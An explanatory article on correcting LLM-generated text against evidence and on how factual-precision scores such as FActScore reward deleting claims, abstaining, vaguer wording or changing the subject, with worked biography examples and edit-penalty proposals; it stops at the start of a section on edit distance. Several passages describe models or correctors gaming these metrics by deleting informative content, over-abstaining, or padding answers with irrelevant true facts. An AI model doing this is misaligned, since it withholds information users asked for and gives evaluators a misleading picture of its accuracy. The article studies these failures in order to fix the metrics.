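# Minimal-edit correction of generated text and the deletion loophole in factuality scores

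## What is a correction, and what does a factuality score count?

Large language models write fluent text that can mix true statements with false ones. Factual error correction compares a finished text with evidence, such as an encyclopedia or web search results, and returns a revised version. Factuality scoring measures how accurate a text is, usually by splitting it into short statements and counting how many the evidence supports. Researchers often judge a corrector by how much the score rises after revision. A corrector can raise the score by repairing false statements, but also by deleting them or by deleting nearly the whole text.

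### Correcting a text against evidence

Correcting a text after a model has written it requires no access to the model. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes this as the practical choice when nobody can retrain the model, which is normally the case for anyone building on a closed commercial system.

Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, defined the task for single sentences. A corrector retrieves evidence about a sentence and rewrites it so that the new sentence is intelligible on its own, is supported by the evidence, and addresses the original error. Support alone is not enough, because a system given the false sentence "France is in South America" could return "France is a republic", which is true but unrelated to the error. The correction they want is "France is in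 Europe". *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) adds that the corrector should leave a sentence unchanged if it is already correct.

Correcting longer passages takes more steps. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) writes questions about a passage, searches the web for each one, and tests whether the passage and the retrieved snippet give the same answer. It edits the passage only where they disagree, with instructions to change as little as possible. In one of the demonstrations used to guide the system, a four-sentence passage about breathing states that a sleeper's nostrils switch after 45 minutes, but an article found by search gives about 2 hours. The edit replaces the figure and leaves the other three sentences unchanged.

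Every revision breaks down into insertions, deletions and substitutions, and edit distance is the smallest number of these that turns one text into another. The nostril repair is a substitution, which was possible because the evidence contained the right figure. Often the evidence contains nothing on the point, so a corrector has nothing to substitute and must either leave the statement as it is or delete it. Thorne and Vlachos met this problem in their training data, where human annotators had marked each sentence as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They trained their corrector without the last group because those sentences came with no evidence to correct from.

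Later systems specify how to handle such statements. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of the passages that support or contradict each statement to estimate the probability that it is true. A statement counts as true if this probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5. A language model then rewrites the text, correcting the false statements using the evidence and omitting the unverified ones. The system repeats this process in a loop and keeps a revision only if the share of supported statements has risen.

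Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave human editors a similar rule in *FACTSCORE*, the paper that introduced the widely used score of that name. The editors could replace a wrong name or number with the right one, or delete the fact if it was not easy to replace. They were to add new information only where necessary. For example, an editor would correct a biography that gives Bob's university as Yale when he attended New York University, but would not add a university to a biography that mentions none.

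### Splitting a text into claims

A single true-or-false verdict is too coarse for a passage, and often for a sentence. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined, sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore score individual claims, or atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.

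A language model usually does the splitting, following a written prompt. *MaxIM* (2026) instructs the model to write complete sentences with one fact each, use explicit nouns instead of pronouns so that each claim can stand alone, and omit nothing. The prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) limits the list to claims relevant to the user's question and includes repeated claims only once. Its example splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017.

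*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that dividing the same text into different numbers of claims produces different scores. For example, one demonstration that Min and colleagues wrote for their splitting model extracts three nested claims from a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. If the text had named the wrong mission, two of the three claims would fail. A splitter that produced one claim for the mission and another for the year might record only one failure.

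People and machines also divide text differently. Min and colleagues had human experts revise the machine's claims, and the experts split them further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. More recent models still differ from human splitters. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared automatic splits with human-written claims for 635 sentences. The best method, which used Gemini-3-Pro and handled one sentence at a time, reached an F1 of 81.8 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of machine claims that match a human one with the share of human claims that the machine found.)

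### Checking each claim

The next step is to check each claim against a source of evidence. In the automatic version of FActScore, a search component fetches passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model uses them to label the claim true or false. OpenAI's grading model searches the web up to three times per claim and labels the claim true, false or unsure.

Checkers use different labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual) and gives credit only for supported claims. The human annotators in the FActScore study used three: supported, not-supported and irrelevant. "Not-supported" covered both claims that Wikipedia contradicted and claims on which Wikipedia had no evidence. The score treats these two cases alike, but they differ for a corrector, since only a contradicted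 claim comes with evidence that can be used to repair it.

A statement can be supported by a source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. Gao and colleagues mostly avoid the word "fact-checking" for this reason. A true statement can also be marked unsupported because the source being checked doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues took 30 claims judged unsupported that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, searched the whole web for them, and found support for three. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention. A corrector that relied on Wikipedia alone would have had grounds to delete that claim.

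### The FActScore definition

With claims and labels in hand, the score itself is simple. Let n(y) be the number of claims in a response y, and s(y) the number of those claims that the chosen source supports. The factual precision of the response is

f(y) = s(y) / n(y)

For a model M and a set of prompts x, FActScore is the expected value of that fraction, given that the model responds:

FActScore(M) = E( f(M(x)) | M responds to x )

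The score is the average of each response's fraction over the prompts that the model answered, excluding those it declined to answer, which the literature calls abstentions. A response with five claims counts as much as one with fifty. Irrelevant claims remain in n(y) and so lower the score.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the definition:

1. Whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate.
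2. Every claim has the same weight.
3. Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

The researchers chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because that combination meets the conditions reasonably well, though not fully. When two annotators labeled the same responses, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system, and the researchers attributed about 70% of the disagreements to claims that were genuinely debatable. For instance, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer includes "inventor", although he commercialized the metal detector rather than inventing it.

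Weighting every claim equally is another simplification. In a biography of Ylona Garcia, the claim that *ASAP* is a TV show counts as much as the claim that she appeared in it, though only the second is about her.

Conflicts within the source are harder for a corrector than for a score, because the corrector has to choose a version. For example, Wikipedia pages disagree on whether the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009. Under the annotation rules in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), annotators weigh the reliability and number of sources on each side. They edit the claim if the refuting side is stronger and otherwise leave it unchanged.

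### The 2023 human study

Min and colleagues first applied the definition by hand. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, of varying fame and from different regions of the world, and asked three commercial systems for a biography of each. Freelancers corrected the machine-made lists of claims, and a separate group with fact-checking experience labeled the claims, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

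| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Claims per response | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Abstentions | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |

PerplexityAI was the only one of the three with a search engine. Of ChatGPT's total, 50.0% was supported, 27.5% not supported, 8.3% irrelevant, and 14.2% abstentions. The score leaves out abstentions, so ChatGPT's is 50.0 divided by the sum of the first three, 85.8, which gives 58.3. Its score was 80% for the best-known group of people and 16% for the most obscure.

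The scores also depend on the checker. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) reused the human-labeled claims and had four openly available models check them. For InstructGPT, the human score was 42.5, while Qwen gave 42.8 and Olmo gave 67.1. For PerplexityAI, the human score was 71.5, while Qwen gave 52.6 and Olmo gave 82.4. All four checkers ranked the three systems in the same order as the human annotators. FActScores are therefore more trustworthy for ranking systems under one checker than for comparing percentages from different checkers.

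The 2023 results are out of date as a measure of what models can do. In 2025 OpenAI gave newer models biography prompts from FActScore and checked the answers with its own web-searching grader. When the models had web access, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* chart shows errors in 1.0% of claims for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for the older model o3. When they did not, its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* chart shows 3.7% and 24.2%. An error rate of 1.0% is not equivalent to a FActScore of 99, because the grader checked claims against the web instead of Wikipedia, considered only relevant claims, and could label a claim "unsure". The grader also makes mistakes. In a related test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that it agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims, though on inspection the grader had tended to catch more real errors than the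 humans.

Developers still count claims, but they now tend to report other figures too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one error. An earlier chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, includes the number of correct claims per response (7.2 for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3), a difference that the percentage of wrong claims alone would not show.

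### One biography and five editors

Scoring rules are easier to compare with an invented example, a 500-character biography made up of ten 50-character claims. The evidence supports six of the claims. Two others state a wrong year, and the evidence gives the right one, so each can be corrected by substituting four characters. The evidence neither supports nor contradicts the last two, which may be true.

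Five editors receive this text and the same evidence.

| Editor | What the editor does | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Changes nothing | The original ten claims |
| B | Deletes the four unsupported claims | The six claims that were supported from the start |
| C | Keeps only the surest claim | One supported claim of 50 characters |
| D | Fixes both years and deletes the two claims without evidence | Eight supported claims, two of them repaired |
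| E | Replaces the whole text with unrelated true statements | Nothing about the person |

Editor D works much like FactCorrector and follows the rule that Min and colleagues gave their human editors. Editor B has the same evidence as D, including both correct years, but uses neither year. Editor E replaces a whole biography in the same way that "France is a republic" replaces a sentence about geography.

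## How can deleting text produce a perfect score?

Factual precision is the fraction of a text's statements that the evidence source supports, so an editor can raise it by deleting unsupported statements. The scores below for the five edited biographies assume that editor E's replacement text contains ten statements and that the evidence source supports them all.

| Editor | Supported claims / all claims | Precision | Supported facts about the person |
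|---|---|---|---|
| A (changes nothing) | 6/10 | 0.60 | 6 |
| B (deletes four claims) | 6/6 | 1.00 | 6 |
| C (keeps one claim) | 1/1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| D (repairs two, deletes two) | 8/8 | 1.00 | 8 |
| E (changes the subject) | 10/10 | 1.00 | 0 |

Editors B, C, D and E all have the same precision. D's two repairs score no higher than B's deletions, and C loses no points for deleting five sound claims. A corrector like FactCorrector, which keeps a revision only if the share of supported claims has risen, would accept both B's text and D's.

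### The marginal rule

The five editors knew which claims the evidence supported. A model that writes or revises without that knowledge has to work with probabilities. Suppose a text has n claims, and the evidence supports claim i with probability pᵢ. The expected precision is the average of these probabilities:

f = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Deleting a claim with probability p leaves n − 1 claims, whose probabilities add up to nf − p. The change in expected precision is therefore

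(nf − p) / (n − 1) − f = (f − p) / (n − 1)

This is positive exactly when p is less than f, so deleting a claim raises expected precision whenever its chance of support is below the text's current precision. For example, deleting a claim that is 90% likely to be supported raises the expected precision of a text that averages 95%.

Each repetition of the step deletes the least probable remaining claim, so the text shrinks. If five claims have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, the first deletion removes the 0.40 claim, the second removes the 0.70 claim, and so on.

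| Claims left | Expected precision | Expected number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The claim at 0.80 was above average at the start, but deleting the claim at 0.40 raised the average to 0.84, so deleting the claim at 0.80 would now raise it further. The weakest remaining claim is always below the average unless all the remaining claims are equally likely, so repeated deletion leaves only the most likely claim. A model that answers in one sentence can therefore top a table of precision scores.

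The rule also applies to writing, since adding a claim that is less likely to be supported than the average lowers expected precision. Models' later claims tend to be less well supported. Min and colleagues found that precision fell towards the end of a biography for all three systems they studied. They suggest that models put well-documented facts such as nationality and profession first, and that early errors lead to later ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports precision of about 94.5% for biographies of 100 words, 92.2% for 200 words and 90.5% for around 500. If claims are spread evenly over the words, the extra 400 words in the longest biographies were about 89.5% supported. Leaving them out would raise a model's precision, although most readers who asked for a biography would probably want them.

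### What does an empty text score?

Deleting the last remaining claim leaves zero supported claims out of zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The score's designer has to choose what score a text with no claims receives, and each choice favors a different version of the five-claim text.

| Convention for an empty text | Best version of the five-claim text | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the average | The surest claim, or nothing if the other responses average above 0.95 | 0.95, or none |
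| Score it 0 | The surest claim | 0.95 |
| Add 1 to every denominator | The four surest claims | 0.67 |
| Count it as fully supported | Nothing | 1.00 |

FActScore leaves empty responses out of its average, so the marginal rule applies to whole responses. A model raises its average by declining any prompt on which it would score below that average. ChatGPT did far worse on obscure people than on famous ones, so it could have raised its score a lot by refusing to write about obscure people. The treatment of abstentions also affects comparisons between models. In the 2023 human study, ChatGPT led InstructGPT by 15.8 points with abstentions left out, but it would have led by 7.7 points if each abstention had scored 0.

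If an empty text scores 0, a model can no longer score well by writing nothing. Deleting unsupported claims can still raise the score as long as at least one claim remains. A model with no information about a person now scores better on average by guessing than by writing nothing, because a guess might be supported.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With F supported claims out of T, the smoothed precision is F/(T + 1). An empty text gets 0, and editors A to E get 0.55, 0.86, 0.50, 0.89 and 0.91. D now beats B, and C comes last, but E comes first because its text has the most supported claims. The correction also shrinks as texts get longer. A text with 20 claims, all supported, gets 0.95, and one with 50 gets 0.98. The paper adds a separate reward for detail to prevent short answers, rather than relying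 on this correction.

The last convention is common in work on conformal factuality, a statistical method that deletes doubtful claims. The method scores each claim, uses questions with already checked claims to set a cut-off, and removes claims that score below it. It aims to ensure that every remaining claim is supported in a chosen share of responses, such as 95%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, point out that counting an empty response as factual can inflate the results. They propose reporting how many responses keep at least one claim and computing factuality only over those responses.

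Deleting claims can greatly inflate the score. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applied the method to two models on three sets of 60 questions. Without filtering, between 55.6% and 76.0% of responses were fully supported. With a 95% target, this rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of claims, and only 10% to 51% of responses kept any text.

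The most extreme case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where 96.4% of responses counted as fully supported but 90.3% of all responses were empty. Among the responses that still had content, 71.7% were fully supported. This figure is imprecise even though it is averaged over 100 splits of the data, because each test used 30 questions and left only about three non-empty responses. With a looser target of 80%, almost two thirds of responses had content, and 70.3% of those were fully supported. The stricter filter therefore emptied most of the responses that the looser one had left with content, without making the rest noticeably more reliable.

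### Abstention

Declining to answer deletes the whole answer. For short questions with one right answer, the counterpart of factual precision is accuracy over attempted questions:

accuracy over attempted = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure in SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The paper reports it next to the share of all questions answered correctly, and likens the two to precision and recall.

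Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong when it attempts them all, and can identify its high-confidence answers.

| Questions answered | Accuracy over attempted | Correct out of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40% | 40% |
| The 40 it knows | 100% | 40% |
| The 10 it is surest of | 100% | 10% |
| None | Undefined | 0% |

The model's accuracy over attempted questions can rise from 40% to 100% without the model learning anything. This metric also can't distinguish the useful strategy of answering 40 questions from the overcautious one of answering ten. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, a degenerate model that always outputs "I don't know" and so makes no errors.

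Their main concern is the opposite incentive. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, and guessing never lowers the score. In the table, the share correct out of all 100 is the same whether the model gives 60 wrong answers or leaves those questions blank. Replacing a measure that rewards silence with this one would therefore reward guessing instead.

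Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the four strategies in the table score −20, 40, 10 and 0, so the useful one ranks first. With a nine-point penalty, a model gains by answering only if it is more than 90% sure. They acknowledge that the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

Real models abstain at such different rates that this effect can change their rankings. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tested models on 2,104 difficult questions without search tools. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and declined 67.6%, while GPT-5.1 answered 43.2% correctly and declined 11.3%. On attempted questions, GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher, 49.6% to 48.7%. In a second test, with web search, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on attempted questions (89.7%) but ranked sixth by share of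 all questions answered correctly (69.8%). For the test without search, the leaderboard uses the share of all questions answered correctly as its main measure, noting that accuracy on attempted questions "incentivizes hedging".

### Vaguer wording and a change of subject

A text can also lose information while keeping its number of claims. *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples "He is a person" and "Paris is located on the earth", which are correct but tell the reader almost nothing. In the running example, an editor who changed both wrong years to "in the twentieth century" could match editor D's eight supported claims and perfect precision, even though D gives the actual years.

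Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure this loss by how far a claim narrows the field. If N people exist in a database and a claim fits k of them, its information is

I = 1 − log k / log N

Of the 12,352,844 people in the Wikidata database, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. "Is a person" is true of everyone in the database, so it carries none. If true, all three statements count fully toward precision.

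When a detail is doubtful, making the claim vaguer can be the right edit. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were already nearly two decades old. As Goren and colleagues note, "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and still informative. They also compared making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them, using five models. On FActScore's biography prompts, vaguer wording reduced the error rate by about 21% on average when both methods kept the same amount of information.

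*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats vagueness and abstention as points on one scale. A precise claim rules out most possibilities, a vague claim rules out fewer, and an abstention rules out none. Under a grading rule that does not penalize generality, a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, became more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult question set. That result is useful to someone who prefers a safe, broad answer, but it does not mean that the smaller model contains more knowledge.

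Changing the subject removes the information that the reader asked for and puts other true statements in its place. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. They saw a milder version in their early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and continued with a long list of correct facts about immigration law. (*Core* (2024) suspects that obvious or repeated facts about the right subject can raise precision too.)

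Some versions of FActScore partly block this move. Human annotators would give editor E a 0, because irrelevant claims count against the score. The automatic version has no label for irrelevance, but the person's Wikipedia page would not support most unrelated statements. A checker that searches the whole web and ignores relevance would give E a perfect score.

### A flaw in the metric or a misuse of it?

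When Min and colleagues defined FActScore, they wrote that a model could score higher by abstaining too often or by writing fewer facts, "even if these are not desired". They left recall to future work and recommended publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims with every FActScore.

Min and colleagues' software returns both figures alongside the score. Precision alone would miss a large difference between Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small models from 2023. In the published results, their precision is 39.7 and 38.9, but Alpaca wrote 17.4 claims per response and Vicuna 45.6, which is roughly 7 supported claims against 18. By default, the software also lowers the score of any response with fewer than ten claims. In the running example, this would penalize C, but also B and D, and would not affect A's uncorrected text.

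A count of claims cannot show whether a text includes the important ones. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate in what it says but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) argues that the metric is at fault, because a faithful answer should be informative as well as accurate. It uses Formula 1 timing data, from which a program can list every fact that an explanation of a race decision should contain. Among six models writing in Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision (0.887) but stated only 46% of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision (0.815) and stated 84%. Grok led GPT-5.5 in precision by only 0.001, so its first place means little, but the difference in coverage is large. In English, Grok stated 84% of the facts with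 a precision of 0.878, which shows that a model can be precise without leaving much out.

Precision is a sound way to rank texts that have the same subject and the same number of claims, because the text with higher precision also contains more supported claims. Correction breaks this condition because the corrector determines how many claims remain. Judging correctors by precision alone is therefore a misuse, but an easy one to make, since Min and colleagues themselves proposed using FActScore to help correct model outputs. Publishing claim counts would separate B, C and D, which have six, one and eight claims, but E, with its ten unrelated statements, would still rank above all three.

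## Why must a correction task charge for editing?

Someone who asks for a correction has supplied a particular text and wants it back with the errors fixed. The case for charging for edits has four steps:

1. The task is to repair a given text.
2. A support score takes only the output into account.
3. Every fully supported output therefore gets the top score, even if it has nothing to do with the input.
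4. A score for correction must therefore also compare the output with the input.

Thorne and Vlachos built this comparison into their definition of the task. A correction must be intelligible, be supported, and address the error in the original sentence. A reader can check the first two requirements from the correction alone, but needs the original to check the third. For example, a reader who sees only "France is a republic" cannot tell that it fails as a correction.

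In one human evaluation, the best system trained without example corrections produced a supported sentence in 57.9% of cases, but raters judged that it had corrected the error in only 40.0%. A score based only on support would have counted all 57.9% as successes, though some of the gap may come from sentences that needed no correction.

### Over-erasure

In these systems, a masker first blanked out the words that seemed responsible for the error, and a corrector then filled the blanks using the evidence. If the masker blanked out too much, the corrector could no longer recover what the sentence had been about. Thorne and Vlachos call this failure over-erasure.

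One masker blanked the words that most influenced a fact-checking model's verdict. It blanked more than five consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) in 15% of cases, and four in 32%. The sentences were only about nine tokens long, so blanking five removed roughly half of a typical sentence. A simpler masker, which blanked only words missing from the evidence, blanked five in a row in 3% of cases and four in 9%.

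After over-erasure, a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign became a claim about her date of birth. The new claim could be accurate whether or not the original figure was right. *Converge to the Truth* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem and includes the number of changed words in its system's objective, alongside fluency and support.

More recent systems still face the problem. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared ways of repairing 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Deleting every claim that failed a check against the source reduced the share of answers judged to contain unsupported content by 39 percentage points and kept 64.3% of the text. Rewriting such claims where possible reduced it by 28 points and kept 80.1%. The study's main judge, a language model,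 produced these results. The reductions were quite different when two other models judged the answers, but deletion still ranked first.

One claim in the study included a woman's arrest date, which the source did not support, and her possible prison sentence, which it did. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the prison sentence. The researchers conclude that a repair system can look arbitrarily good on a hallucination metric by deleting more of the answer.

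### A price on edits

The simplest way to include the input is to subtract a charge for changing it. For an original text x and a revision y,

score = f(y) − λ · e(x, y)

Here f(y) is factual precision, e(x, y) is the fraction of the text edited, and λ is the weight of the penalty for editing. With λ = 1, an edit to 1% of the text is worthwhile only if it raises precision by more than one percentage point. The next section covers how to compute e, but for the 500-character biography we can simply count the characters each editor deletes or replaces. Editor D replaces eight characters in the two years and deletes two 50-character claims, a total of 108 characters, or 0.216 of the text.

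| Editor | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (changes nothing) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B (deletes four claims) | 1 − 0.4λ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| C (keeps one claim) | 1 − 0.9λ | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| D (repairs two, deletes two) | 1 − 0.216λ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| E (changes the subject) | 1 − λ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

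With no penalty for editing, B, C, D and E tie. Any positive λ puts D first among them, because correcting a year takes four characters of editing and deleting the claim takes 50. If λ is too high, even good corrections stop being worthwhile. Above about 1.85, A scores highest of the five editors, despite leaving both wrong years in place.

A sixth editor, F, who fixes the years but keeps the two claims without evidence, would score 0.80 − 0.016λ. F ties with D at λ = 1 and stays ahead of A until λ reaches 12.5. As λ rises, a corrector that can choose any of these edits first stops deleting claims it cannot check, and only much later stops fixing years, so choosing λ partly means deciding whether to keep unverified claims.

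A tiny penalty for editing is enough to break a tie but may not prevent excessive deletion. In the earlier example of five equally long claims, with probabilities of support from 0.95 down to 0.40, precision alone favored deleting all but the surest claim. With a penalty of λ times the fraction of the original text deleted, removing a claim raises the score only if expected precision rises by more than 0.2λ. With λ = 0.3, deleting the weakest claim raises the score from 0.75 to 0.78, but deleting the next one lowers it to 0.76, so the corrector stops at four claims. With λ = 0.1, every deletion still raises the score until only one claim remains.

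### Budgets and tie-breaks

A task can set a hard budget instead of penalizing each edit. The corrector then maximizes precision but may edit no more than a fixed fraction of the text. A budget of 25% allows D's revision and rules out those of B, C and E. This rule is easy to explain, and nobody has to decide how much precision an edit is worth. But edits within the budget carry no penalty, so a budget of 40% lets B tie with D again. A budget of 10% rules out D, and F's partial correction becomes the best choice. The right budget depends on how many errors a text contains, which nobody knows before checking it.

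Another rule is to put correctness first and use the size of the edit only to choose between valid repairs, preferring the smallest necessary change. *CLFEC* (2026), which defines a joint task of linguistic and factual correction for Chinese professional writing, follows this rule. For example, if a medical record's chief complaint contradicts the diagnosis, the corrector should change the wrong term rather than rewrite the description.

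Statistical agencies have long used a similar principle to correct survey answers that contradict each other. *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (Massoli, 2026) traces it to 1976 work by Fellegi and Holt, who sought the smallest weighted set of answers to change. Massoli shows that if a score counts only broken rules, all valid corrections tie, however many answers they change. Adding a penalty for changes separates them, but if the penalty is too high, a record with few changes that still breaks rules can score best.

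Massoli also shows that this cannot happen if λ times the amount of editing in some valid correction is less than the smallest penalty that any invalid record can receive. In the biography, a version with at most ten claims and at least one unsupported claim falls short of perfect precision by at least 0.10. The editing penalty for D's correction is 0.216λ. Any positive λ below 0.10/0.216, or about 0.46, therefore guarantees that the winner among versions with at most ten claims is a fully supported text with the fewest possible edits. This bound is cautious, since D stays ahead of F until λ = 1.

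Putting correctness first works well when a repair is clearly valid or invalid, as with survey rules, but not when claims have different probabilities of being supported. In the five-claim text, a rule that maximizes expected precision before considering edits would still delete everything except the claim with a 0.95 probability of support. A penalty for editing avoids this by weighing small gains in precision against the text deleted to get them.

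### Is it enough to ask for minimal edits?

A developer could instruct the corrector to change as little as possible. This may well affect what the model writes, but it does not change which output scores best. Even if all five editors had received that instruction, B, C, D and E would still have a precision of 1.00. A developer who used precision to choose between drafts, or to train a model, would have no reason to prefer the draft that followed the instruction.

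Experiments on computer code show that asking models to edit less reduces unnecessary changes but doesn't eliminate them. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 Python functions, so they knew the smallest fix for each, and measured how much more than that the models changed. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 on a normalized scale and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. The request takes almost no effort and is clearly worth making, but it left about two thirds of the excess in place.

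A stricter instruction, which limited edits to three lines, did better in a test on one model, Qwen3-14B, reducing its excess from 0.123 to 0.024. The limit suited this test unusually well because no bug needed changes to more than two lines.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a smaller model with different rewards. When the reward depended only on whether the code worked, the average excess editing was 0.189 and 73.5% of repairs worked. When the reward also penalized excess edits, the average excess was 0.050 and 78.2% of repairs worked. In this case, the penalty did not make the model worse at fixing bugs.

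Models correcting grammar often rewrite sentences that were already correct. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) states that this problem persists even with carefully designed prompts. Karpo and Chernodub (2026) are more optimistic in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*. Telling the models to make minimal edits improved the main score of six of the seven they tested by 1.1 to 10.9 points, although the models also missed more real errors. With their best prompt, Gemini 3.1-Pro came within 0.38 points of the best single model trained for the task.

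That result suggests that instructions can be very effective with strong models, but it depended on a score that penalizes needless edits. Karpo and Chernodub refined their prompts with an AI agent that proposed one change at a time, and kept a change only if it improved this score. If they had scored only the output's grammar, the same procedure could have favored prompts that encouraged rewriting.

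### Where a price on edits goes wrong

The penalty for editing also applies to necessary changes. If every claim in a text is false and the correction replaces all of it, the corrected text scores 1 − λ and the original scores 0. With λ above 1, leaving the text unchanged would score higher than correcting it.

One solution is to penalize only changes beyond those the task requires. In the training reward that Zhu and colleagues used, a failed repair gets −0.2, while a working one gets 0.1 minus its excess over the smallest known fix. A large but necessary change therefore incurs no penalty, and doing nothing counts as a failure. This can still be too harsh, since a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores below a failed one. *CROCODIL* (2026) instead scales its penalty by the size of a human developer's edit for the same task. Both methods need a reference correction, which doesn't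 exist for generated text in ordinary use.

Edit size is also an imperfect guide to whether a change was needed. A reviewer working with Zhu and colleagues examined 100 working repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear. A penalty on edit size would also count against the 17 valid fixes. Some tasks also call for extensive rewriting. Karpo and Chernodub distinguish minimal-edit correction, which helps language learners revise their own errors, from fluency correction, which may restructure a sentence to make it sound native. A heavy penalty on edits suits only minimal-edit correction.

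A small edit can do a lot of damage. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 160 cases from a system that corrects answers about heart disease. In 15 of them, the checker wrongly rejected a correct claim and the system rewrote it into an error. In another 11, the system weakened a medically defensible claim until the checker accepted it. Changing one number or adding "may" alters only a few characters, so a penalty on edits would do little to prevent either problem.

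Finally, correcting one statement can make others wrong. In one of Massoli's examples, a household says it received a housing allowance and then gives the amount. Changing the first answer to "no" requires deleting the amount. If a biography gives the wrong year for a person's move to Paris and then says she married "three years later", correcting the year may also require changing the interval. A corrector that changes both receives a larger edit penalty than one that changes only the year and leaves the marriage in the wrong year. Precision might not show the difference if the evidence doesn't give the date of the marriage. Massoli's framework can exempt answers that follow automatically from others from the penalty, because the questionnaire's rules identify them. In ordinary prose, the corrector has to work out which later statements depend on the one it changed.

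## How is the amount of change measured?

Penalizing edits requires measuring how much a revision differs from the original. The simplest measures count changed characters. Others compare the revision with a human-written correction and give credit for changes that appear in both. Neither approach measures meaning directly, so evaluators sometimes ask people or language models whether the revision preserves the original's meaning.

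### Levenshtein and Hamming distance

Levenshtein distance, the usual form of edit distance, is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes.

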